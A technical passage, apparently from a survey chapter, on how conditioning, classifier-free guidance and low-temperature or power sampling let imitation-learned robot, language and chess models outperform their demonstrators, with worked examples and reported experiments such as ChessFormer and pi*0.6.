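- At least a fraction $c$ of the demonstrators' attempts from every starting state achieve the requested return.
- At each step, the outcome of an action differs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\delta$.
- The requested return falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

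If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task has $h$ steps, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\delta\left(\frac{1}{c} + 2\right)h^2 .$$

When the environment is deterministic apart from its starting state, $\delta$ is zero and so is the shortfall. If the operator also asks for the best achievable return, and the demonstrators sometimes achieve it, the policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly with a little randomness. For a 10-step task with $\delta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the bound on the shortfall is 12, which is more than the largest possible return. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct problems where it grows in proportion to $\delta/c$.

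According to Paster and colleagues, a policy conditioned on any kind of label can reliably achieve what the label describes only if, given the same history, each next state is as likely among trajectories with that label as among all trajectories. The gamble fails this test because it pays off 10% of the time overall but every time among trajectories that returned 10.

They also point out that researchers had tested these methods mostly on Atari games and simulated running robots, which are deterministic or nearly so. Good scores on D4RL are therefore weak evidence that a return-conditioned policy will perform well when outcomes depend on chance.

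### Classifier-free guidance

If conditioning leaves too much bad behaviour in place, an obvious next step is to strengthen the label's influence, which diffusion models usually do with classifier-free guidance. Decision Diffuser combined this guidance with less random sampling. Classifier-free guidance grew out of a method by Dhariwal and Nichol, who trained a separate classifier to recognise the label in noisy samples and used its gradient to steer sampling. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains how Ho and Salimans then removed the classifier by getting the same gradient from the diffusion model itself.

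During training, the label is missing from a random fraction of the examples. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes, this teaches one network to make both a conditional prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x, y)$, and an unconditional one, $\epsilon_\theta(x, \varnothing)$. At each sampling step, the program combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big].$$

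Setting $\omega = 0$ ignores the label, $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary conditioning, and larger values exaggerate the difference the label makes. Flow-matching models use the same combination with velocities in place of noise predictions. Some papers start from the conditional prediction and add a multiple of the difference, so their scale equals $\omega - 1$.

To see what this does, recall that the noise prediction stands for the score, the gradient of the log density. Bayes' rule turns the difference between the two scores into the gradient of a classifier:

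$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The guided score is therefore $\nabla_x \log p(x) + \omega \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$, which is the score of a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{\omega}.$$

The exponent $\omega$ applies only to the label's likelihood, whereas lowering the temperature would raise the whole probability to a power. The base rate $p(x)$ therefore keeps its original weight, while the evidence from the label counts $\omega$ times.

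In the earlier example, good episodes are 4.5 times as likely as bad ones to get the label, so each unit of $\omega$ multiplies the odds of good behaviour by 4.5. At $\omega = 2$, the weights are $0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.243$ for good episodes and $0.7 \times 0.2^2 = 0.028$ for bad ones, so 90% of the behaviour is good.

| Guidance scale | Good behaviour, if 30% of the data are good | Good behaviour, if 3% are good |
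|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3% |
| 1 | 66% | 12% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% |
| 3 | 98% | 74% |

These figures assume that every bad episode has the same 20% chance of passing as good. Guidance can correct for random labelling errors like these, but it amplifies consistent ones, and annotators' errors may be less random than assumed. If annotators always pass one kind of bad episode, making up a fifth of the bad ones, and reject all the others, then $p(y \mid x) = 1$ for the kind they miss, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1. Ordinary conditioning still gives 66% good behaviour, but $\omega = 2$ now gives 63%, because the exponent reduces the weight of good episodes, which annotators occasionally reject.

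Guidance reduces the influence of luck only in some cases. When both actions return either 1 or 0, guidance at $\omega = 2$ would make the policy choose the better one 90% of the time instead of 50%. When only the gamble can return 10, guidance has no effect, because a policy conditioned on a return of 10 already chooses the gamble every time.

### What the guided sampler really draws

A guided diffusion sampler doesn't draw exactly from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{\omega}$, as *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) points out. To do so, it would need the score of a noised version of that distribution at each noise level. Guidance instead combines the scores of the separately noised conditional and unconditional distributions, which generally gives a different result. *What does guidance do?* (2024) cites a proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that the two differ even in a simple Gaussian case.

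Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out the guided distribution exactly for a simplified model. They modelled the conditional distribution as several Gaussian peaks and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian in the middle, because unconditional networks tend to be cruder. Guidance pushes the peaks away from the centre and concentrates samples around the output produced from zero initial noise. In one dimension, with peaks at −3 and 3 and a guidance scale of 3, their formula puts the guided peaks at about −8 and 8, where the original conditional distribution has almost no probability.

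Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models, where they show up as exaggerated features and less variety. In a robot, the counterpart would be commands more extreme than any the demonstrators gave. The 90% in the example above is therefore idealised. A real guided policy might select the right kind of behaviour but carry it out in a way no demonstrator did.

### Guidance as policy improvement

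Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connect guidance to reinforcement learning through the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better its expected return is than the average for that state. They prove that if the probability of the label never falls as the advantage rises, the distribution $\mu(a \mid s)\,p(y \mid s,a)^{\omega}$ does at least as well as the demonstrators' policy. If the label's probability grows exponentially with the advantage, this distribution is the regularised solution sought in offline reinforcement learning, and a larger $\omega$ corresponds to a weaker penalty for straying from the demonstrators' policy. An engineer can change $\omega$ after training, whereas most offline methods need a new training run for each value of the equivalent setting.

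The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. To see what happens without them, Frans and colleagues trained policies on simulated tasks from OGBench. In one set of experiments, the label was a goal state that the recorded trajectory reached later, so they did not need to estimate values. They compared no conditioning, ordinary conditioning and guidance at a fixed scale of 3. The table gives success rates in per cent for five tasks.

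| Task | $\omega = 0$ | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, simulated point | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Moving one cube, camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Rearranging a scene, camera images | 7 | 25 | 40 |
| Maze with teleporters, simulated point | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Moving two cubes, camera images | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Across all 24 tasks, raising the guidance weight $\omega$ from 1 to 3 increased the average success rate on 17, lowered it on 3 and left it unchanged on 4. Many of the changes are only a point or two, and some tasks stay near zero at every setting.

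A second set of experiments used a value estimate to label an action as good if its estimated advantage was at least zero. The state and action fully determine this label, so $p(y \mid s,a)$ is always 0 or 1 and the exponent should have no effect. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, yet found that raising $\omega$ could still improve performance. The gains in this case do not come from the mechanism in the theory. One possible explanation is that the trained network blurs the boundary between good and bad actions and guidance sharpens it again.

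On the nut-fitting task with multi-human data, guidance reached 16.7%, against 3.3% for a diffusion policy that gave more weight to high-advantage actions during training. Both figures are well below the 52.7% that Mandlekar and colleagues got from plain behaviour cloning on the same data. The comparison is not fair, because they used a different training set-up and reported each run's best result. Still, given the gap, the experiment supports guidance only as a better way to use a value estimate, not as a better way to learn the task.

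### Labelling single actions: π*0.6

Physical Intelligence used advantage labels on real robots in its model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A robot attempts a task, a person records whether it succeeded, and a separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage comes from comparing predictions made 50 steps apart. If the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If this advantage exceeds a threshold, the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". In use, the policy always receives the positive label.

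This deals with some of the ways bad behaviour gets through. A fumble and the recovery after it can get different labels in the same episode. Luck also matters less, because the prediction at the end of the 50 steps averages over what might happen next, though luck within those steps still affects the label.

There are other sources of error. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of human corrections varies, but they label all of them as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. They also use a cruder advantage estimate in the first stage of training, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. This estimate depends on the rest of the episode, so luck affects it more.

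Raising the threshold makes the positive data cleaner but leaves less of it. Amin and colleagues generally set it so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in the first stage, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts did later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they raised it until only about 10% counted. They left out the label 30% of the time in training, which made guidance possible, but they relied mainly on the threshold. High guidance scales pushed actions towards the edges of what the model had learned and could make the robot move too aggressively, so they kept to scales of about 1.5 to 2.5 when they used guidance.

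The full method more than doubled successful completions per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures compare the policy before and after it trained on data from its own attempts, so the gain is not due to conditioning alone. In a narrower test on T-shirts and shorts, where three methods used the same robot data, the policy trained with advantage conditioning completed far more folds per hour than those trained with weighted cloning or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

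The most direct evidence about removing a bad habit comes from a task in which a robot must fold a T-shirt so that the collar faces up. Amin and colleagues chose a starting position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Conditioning can suppress a specific, clearly defined failure almost completely when the robot can learn from many of its own attempts. Cleaning up a fixed dataset is harder, because the policy gets no fresh examples of the failure and its alternative.

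### Quality tags in π0.7

Ai and colleagues used simpler labels for the company's next model, $\pi_{0.7}$, from April 2026. Each episode has a quality score and a length label, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, and annotators mark the segments where the robot made a mistake.

The mistake tag addresses coarse labels by separating a bad grasp from the good work around it. At run time the prompt specifies the highest quality, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is fast but well within the range of the training data. In training, Ai and colleagues omit all the tags 15% of the time and each tag a further 5% of the time, which lets them apply guidance to the tags as well. They use values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, but their formula starts from the conditional prediction, so as written these correspond to $\omega$ of 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2.

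To test the tags, they trained a version of the model without tags and compared the two on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The version with tags did better on every task, and the difference was largest in successful completions per hour. Part of this difference is expected, because there is no way to request fast work from a model without a speed tag.

A second experiment bears more directly on mixed-quality data. Ai and colleagues ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and the whole set, each with and without tags. The tagged models kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the weaker demonstrations could make the untagged models worse. Both versions were trained on the same recordings, so the tags must account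 for the difference. The experiment shows that the weaker demonstrations did more good than harm when tagged, but it does not measure how often the tagged model still makes mistakes it learned from them.

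## How lowering the temperature changes which actions are chosen

Conditioning requires somebody to label the recordings. Lowering the *temperature* requires only the probabilities that the policy has already learned. To sample from a finite list of actions at temperature $T$, one raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/T}}.$$

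At $T = 1$ the policy is unchanged, and lower temperatures increase the ratios between action probabilities. If one action is twice as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is four times as likely at $T = 1/2$ and sixteen times as likely at $T = 1/4$. Each ratio is raised to the power $k = 1/T$, called the *sharpening factor*. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1, and this limit is called *greedy sampling*. The ranking of the actions never changes, so lowering the temperature can't make a good action overtake a more common bad one.

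### Three demonstrators with different blunders

Suppose three demonstrators contribute equally to a dataset. In some state, each takes the only good action, A, 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first makes blunder B, the second C and the third D. The ideal clone averages the three, so it takes A 40% of the time and makes each blunder 20% of the time. With sharpening factor $k$, A has $2^k$ times the weight of each blunder, so the clone takes A with probability $2^k/(2^k+3)$.

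| Temperature | Chance of A, three different blunders | Chance of A, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 57% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Greedy sampling from the clone always chooses the good action, although a greedy imitation of any single demonstrator would blunder every time. If all three demonstrators make the same blunder (last column), the pooled data have the same split as each demonstrator's data, 60% blunder and 40% good action, and lowering the temperature makes the clone worse.

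Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, though an action only has to be the most common to win, as A does with 40%. Each demonstrator's vote is also divided among actions according to how often they take each one. If each demonstrator instead cast a single vote for their favourite action, A would get no votes. If two of the three shared a blunder, it would tie with A at 40%, and greedy sampling would choose between them at random.

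Small reductions in the error rate at each step add up over a long task. Suppose each step of the earlier 50-step example offers one right action and one wrong one. Sampling at $T = 1/2$ then cuts the per-step error rate of the clone without memory from 3.8% to 0.16% and raises its share of clean attempts from 14% to more than 92%.

Unlike guidance, lowering the temperature can reduce good behaviour when it is rare. In the annotator example, conditioning gave 66% good behaviour when 30% of the recorded episodes were good and 12% when 3% were. Guidance at $\omega = 2$ raised these figures to 90% and 39%. If we treat good and bad episodes as two possible outputs, sampling at $T = 1/2$ would change the conditioning figures to 79% and 2%, because it also amplifies the base rate, which favours the bad episodes.

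All these changes are *global tempering*, which alters how often the policy chooses each mode. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a local version for continuous outputs, which narrows each mode without changing how often the policy chooses it. If A and the three blunders were four clusters of robot movements, local tempering would make each movement more precise, but the policy would still pick A 40% of the time.

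### Propositions 2 to 4

Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model earns a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. Their Proposition 1 shows that this is impossible at $T = 1$, and three further propositions give conditions under which it is possible at a low temperature. These results still assume unlimited data and evenly mixed demonstrators.

**Proposition 2** reduces the question to greedy sampling. If the greedy version of the clone beats the best demonstrator, then so does every version below some positive temperature. This is because the action probabilities approach the greedy ones as $T$ falls to 0, so the average reward approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is strictly above the best demonstrator's reward, the average reward at temperatures close enough to 0 must also be above it. The converse holds because the range of temperatures includes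 0.

Proposition 3 concerns a single noisy expert, who acts at random with probability $\rho$ and optimally otherwise. Random actions add the same amount of probability to every option, so the best action remains the most likely. With ten actions, one of them correct, and $\rho = 0.9$, the expert takes the correct action 19% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time. Greedy sampling from the ideal clone therefore always picks the correct action. This result assumes unlimited data, and a clone trained on a few dozen examples could easily rank a wrong action first.

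**Proposition 4** covers experts with different skills. The possible inputs fall into $n$ areas, and each of the $n$ demonstrators acts optimally in one area and at random in all the others. On any input, the average of the demonstrators is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{n}\,\mu^* + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{uniform},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the optimal policy. This is the noisy expert of Proposition 3 with $\rho = (n-1)/n$, so greedy sampling is optimal everywhere. It beats every demonstrator as long as the test includes inputs from at least two areas. With only one area, that area's specialist would already be optimal.

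The errors must be random for this to work. In the earlier example, one operator was skilled with mugs and the other with bowls, and their clone succeeded half the time. If an operator's failures with the unfamiliar object are spread over many different bad grasps, the correct grasp is the most common one and greedy sampling succeeds every time. If the operator always makes the same bad grasp, the correct and bad grasps tie at 50%.

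Demonstrators' real errors probably fall somewhere between random slips and shared misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a chess player rated 1000 can pass for a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They use this to explain why one of their chess models did not surpass the players it was trained on. Presumably, better players make fewer random slips for low-temperature sampling to remove, and more of their remaining mistakes come from things that none of them understand.

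The paper also defines temperature in an unusual way. Language-model software divides the logarithm of each probability by $T$ and then exponentiates, which gives $p^{1/T}$. Zhang and colleagues' formula divides the probability itself by $T$, so the weights are $\exp(p/T)$. In the example with three different blunders, this would give A a probability of 29% at $T = 1$, below the 40% in the data, and only 43% at $T = 1/4$. The propositions hold under either definition, because both have the same greedy limit and the propositions concern only temperatures sufficiently close to it, but the same value of $T$ generally gives different probabilities under each.

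### Demonstrators who are noisily rational

A second argument for low temperatures needs only one demonstrator and no vote. Suppose people take better actions more often, but not always, in proportion to the exponential of each action's value:

$$\mu(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures the demonstrator's rationality. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best action more and more reliably. Raising these probabilities to the power $1/T$ gives

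$$\pi_T(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T}\, Q(s,a)\Big),$$

so sampling at temperature $T$ is the same as imitating a demonstrator with rationality $\beta/T$. Take the gripper example, where closing early has a value of 0.2 and waiting has a value of 0.9. A demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ waits 80% of the time. A clone of this demonstrator sampled at $T = 1/4$ behaves as though $\beta$ were 8, and waits 99.6% of the time.

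Lowering the temperature also changes the policy in the same way as regularised offline reinforcement learning, whose solution multiplies the demonstrators' policy $\mu$ by an exponential of the value. If $\mu \propto \exp(\beta Q)$, then since $\mu^{1/T} = \mu \cdot \mu^{1/T - 1}$, lowering the temperature multiplies $\mu$ by $\exp\big((1/T - 1)\,\beta\, Q\big)$, up to normalisation. Under this assumption, low-temperature cloning gets the improvement without estimating $Q$, because the demonstrators' action probabilities already reflect it.

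The assumption fails if demonstrators are wrong about what works. They then act on a mistaken value $\tilde Q$, and lowering the temperature makes the policy favor actions with high $\tilde Q$ more consistently. In the version of the gripper example where 60% of operators close too early, a policy sampled at $T = 1/4$ closes too early 84% of the time. Habit and convenience cause the same problem, since an action can be common because it is easy to perform with the remote control.

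Differences in skill are less harmful. If every demonstrator ranks the actions correctly but they have different values of $\beta$, the average of their policies no longer has the exponential form, so the $\beta/T$ rule is no longer exact. The average still ranks the actions correctly, so greedy sampling still picks the best one.

### Tempering each step or the whole sequence

Autoregressive models usually apply temperature to each token separately. Applying it to the probability of the complete sequence instead can favour the opposite choice.

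Suppose a model first chooses between option X, with probability 0.6, and option Y, with probability 0.4. X leads to ten equally likely continuations and Y to only one. At $T = 1/2$, applying the temperature at each step gives X a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and Y a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the model chooses X 69% of the time. Applying it to whole sequences instead gives the ten sequences that begin with X, each with probability 0.06, a total weight of $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$. The single sequence that begins with Y still has a weight of 0.16, so the model chooses Y 82% of the time.

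Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove a formula for the difference. Under whole-sequence tempering, the weight of a next token $a$ is

$$p(a)^{k} \times \sum_{c} p(c \mid a)^{k},$$

where the sum runs over all possible continuations $c$. The first factor is ordinary per-step tempering. The second is 1 when only one continuation is possible and shrinks as the probability spreads over more of them. In the example it is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ for X and 1 for Y. At the last token there is nothing left to continue, and the two methods agree. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) puts it in the language of information theory, whole-sequence tempering favours choices whose continuations have lower Rényi entropy, meaning that their probability is more concentrated.

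The effect of per-step temperature depends on how the designer writes actions as tokens. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of a language model that answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and gives an irrelevant answer the remaining 10% of the time. Two of the actions begin with "tap", so that word has a probability of 0.6. A low per-token temperature therefore nearly eliminates "close door", even though it was as likely as each of the other two actions. Applying the low temperature to whole sequences instead removes the irrelevant answers and keeps the three actions equally likely. Robot models that write each movement as a string of tokens could have the same problem with per-token temperature.

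Ji and colleagues give an example in which looking ahead also improves the answer. Asked for 2 + 2, a model guesses with probability 0.6 and plans with probability 0.4. Guessing is right 55% of the time and planning 95%. At $T = 1/4$, per-step sampling plans only about 16% of the time and is right 74% of the time, up from 71% at $T = 1$. Whole-sequence tempering at the same temperature plans 55% of the time and is right 86% of the time. Greedy sampling is right every time here, because it guesses and then picks the more likely answer, which happens to be correct.

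Whole-sequence tempering favours planning in this example because its outcome is both more predictable and more often correct, but predictability alone would have been enough. In robot recordings, the most predictable action after a pause may be to keep pausing, so tempering the whole sequence could favour hesitation. If the sequence includes future states as well as actions, the second factor also contains the environment's randomness and so penalises any action with an uncertain outcome, even when all the possible outcomes are good.

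### Sampling from the sequence distribution

Computing the second factor exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible for all but short sequences. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) shows by counterexample that no schedule of per-step temperatures can replace this factor. In the counterexample, two opening tokens are equally likely, so per-step sampling gives them equal probability at every temperature, but whole-sequence tempering at $T = 1/2$ gives them 58% and 42%.

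Shih and colleagues dealt with this by training the model further. Sequences occur in the data with a frequency of roughly $p(x)$, so weighting each one by $p(x)^{1/T - 1}$ trains the model towards $p(x)^{1/T}$, and it can then generate text at its normal speed. These weights vary enormously for long texts, so they capped them and, for the language model GPT-2, looked only eight tokens ahead at a mild temperature of 0.95. They tested GPT-2 on analogy questions where three of the four answers began with the same word. With each token chosen greedily, the largest model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.7% after this training, while the smallest model's fell from 27.5% to 23.0%.

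Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a method that requires no training, *power sampling*, which targets the whole-sequence distribution with $k = 4$, or $T = 1/4$. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low per-token temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It decides whether to keep the new version based on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block. With enough attempts, this procedure (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm) would sample from the target distribution exactly. Karan and Du estimate that it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on mathematics problems.

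Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with a direct estimate of the second factor. Their program takes the eight most likely next tokens, or blocks of tokens in the practical version, and samples eight trial continuations of each from the model. This method was up to about ten times faster than the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA). GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here to train on mathematics problems only.

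| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Per-token $T = 1/4$ | Karan and Du | Ji and colleagues | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

In the first row, lowering the ordinary sampling temperature achieves 19 of the 25 points that Karan and Du's method gains, without extra computation. In the last row, it beats both versions of power sampling. In the second row, the two versions' scores differ by 13 points even though both are meant to approximate the same distribution, so at least one must not match it closely. This makes it hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the target distribution and how much from the particular approximation.

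Other researchers have since made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate texts in parallel and reports running 7 to 40 times as fast as Karan and Du's procedure at comparable accuracy. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on the few places where the model is very uncertain about the next token, because whole-sequence tempering changes little elsewhere. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) returns to Shih and colleagues' idea of training the sharpening into the model. Choosing among sixteen candidates had added 12.4 points on MATH500, and the trained model gained 11.6 points while writing only one answer.

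### Does a likelier sequence tend to be a better one?

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a formula that settles when sharpening helps. For any score $r$ of a model's outputs,

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[r] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_k}\big(r, \log p\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution after sharpening by $k$. A little more sharpening raises the average score exactly when better outputs tend to be likelier ones. The same holds for single actions. With three different blunders this covariance is positive, and with a shared blunder it is negative.

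Zenn and Geiping then measured how an answer's probability relates to its correctness in language models. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be correct, so a model's confidence helps predict which questions it can answer. But sharpening chooses between answers to the *same* question, and there the correlation averaged about zero. Of the six benchmarks, only MATH500 had a positive average, and much of the case for power sampling rests on that benchmark. None of the eight sampling methods they compared reliably beat ordinary per-token sampling at a low temperature. The correlation tended to be higher for questions that a model usually got right, which fits the voting argument that sharpening helps most when good answers are already more probable than bad ones.

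Lowering the temperature can also make a correct answer less likely when its probability is split among several routes. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three routes, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer by one route with probability 0.4. At $T = 1$ it is right 60% of the time. Whole-sequence tempering at $T = 1/2$ squares these probabilities, giving the three correct routes a combined weight of 0.12 and the wrong one 0.16, so the model is right only 43% of the time. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this kind of concentration in tests that generated eight answers with power sampling and took the most common one. Compared with voting over ordinary samples, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, power sampling increased the total probability of correct solutions,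 but the strongest wrong answer gained even more.

Power sampling may help less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's procedure on newer models. On MATH500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling at a per-token temperature of 0.6. On the much harder AIME competition problems, it gave no consistent improvement over greedy sampling. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

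Zhang, Lu and colleagues also compared a base model with a version improved by reinforcement learning. The two models had different likeliest next tokens at about 4% of positions. The researchers let the base model write the text but inserted the improved model's choice at those positions, which raised accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the improved model's 19.3%. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when they kept the improved model's opening word but otherwise used the base model's likeliest token at those positions. Much of the gain thus came from tokens that the base model did not rank first, and lowering the per-token temperature makes such tokens rarer.

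## Chess and knowledge-graph tests of low-temperature sampling

Lowering the temperature can make a clone outperform its demonstrators only if their mistakes are scattered, which is hard to know in advance. Chess is convenient for testing this because players have numerical ratings, weak players' games are public, and a strong engine can judge any single move. Zhang and colleagues used chess to test their propositions, training models on weak players' games and measuring how well the models played at different temperatures.

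### ChessFormer

The ChessFormer models are transformers with 50 million parameters. The data came from about a billion games played on the chess site Lichess between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500, which is about average for the site. The training text contained the moves and result of each game, but no player ratings or rewards. The result comes at the end of the text, so the models can't condition their moves on it.

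ChessFormer never receives the rules of chess or a picture of the board. It has to infer the position from the list of moves, which it reads and writes one character at a time.

To rate each model, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, set to three levels. They had first rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 in games against other Lichess bots. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. This rule probably handicaps low temperatures, because a nearly deterministic model will repeat the same illegal move five times. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

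At $T = 0.001$, which is practically greedy, the 1300 model reached a rating of about 1500 and the 1000 model about 1450. The 1000 model's gain is large, since under the usual rating formula a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. At $T = 1$, neither model exceeded its cap, as Proposition 1 predicts. The 1500 model played at about the level of its data even at the lowest temperature.

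ChessFormer writes moves character by character, so greedy sampling picks the most likely next character, which doesn't always lead to the most popular move. Knight moves all begin with N, so several less popular ones can together make N the most likely first character even when the most popular move is a pawn move, just as the two actions beginning with "tap" together outweighed "close door". The experiment therefore tests low-temperature sampling as people ordinarily use it, and only approximately tests the vote over whole moves in the theory.

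### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual moves, in 100 games that the 1000 model played at $T = 0.001$ against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at $T = 1$ and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each one. The average gain from a lower temperature is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_T}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_1}[r(s,a)]\Big],$$

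where $d$ is the distribution of positions in these games and $r(s,a)$ is Stockfish's estimate. Both terms use the same positions, so the difference comes only from the choice of move.

| Temperature | Expected chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's top move | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

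A gain of 2.15 percentage points is larger than it may look, because it is an average per move and these games last about 38 moves. In many positions the temperature hardly matters, while in a few the expected gain is above 5 points. In one published example, Black's queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the model shifts to a safe pawn capture. This unevenness fits the usual picture of weak players, who play reasonably for a while and then blunder at an important moment.

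The table also shows that the vote is far from perfect play. The greedy ChessFormer finds Stockfish's top-ranked move less than a third of the time, whereas under the assumptions of Proposition 4 greedy sampling would always find the best move. In a third of positions, it plays a move outside Stockfish's top five. Some of those moves are probably nearly as good as the top one. Others will be mistakes that many 1000-rated players make, or errors in what the network learned, and the analysis doesn't separate the two.

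### Did the 1500 model fail for lack of diversity?

If Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the 1500 model is right, its training data should be less varied than the other two datasets. To check, they measured the variety of moves in each dataset by normalised entropy:

$$H(s) = \frac{-\sum_a \bar\mu(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \bar\mu(a \mid s)}{\log_2 N(s)},$$

where $\bar\mu(a \mid s)$ is the share of players who chose move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s)$ is the number of legal moves. If there are 32 legal moves and players split evenly between two of them, the value is 0.2. If they spread evenly over all 32, it is 1.

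Average entropy was highest in the 1000 dataset, lower in the 1300 dataset and lowest in the 1500 dataset, as it must be if the explanation is right. Estimating these shares requires many players to have faced the same position, and after about move 16 most positions occur only once. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each dataset and kept positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 positions per dataset. These are mostly openings, with some early middlegames and endgames. Decisive blunders often come later, in positions too rare to be included.

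Entropy also doesn't distinguish variety among good moves from variety among bad ones. Players who choose among five sound openings produce high entropy without making any mistakes, and taking a vote among their moves would improve play little. The theory depends on whether *bad* moves are scattered, and testing that would require scoring the moves as well as counting them.

A limit on how well a network of this size can play blind could also explain why all three models ended up near 1500, whatever the diversity of the data. Three datasets that differ in both skill and variety aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

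More recent work does support the claim that weaker players are more varied. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that predicts human moves. For low-rated players, one of the model's top five guesses is right much more often than its first guess. For players below 1100, the top five include the actual move 86% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to variable choices and less settled opening knowledge, so this evidence too may be partly about openings.

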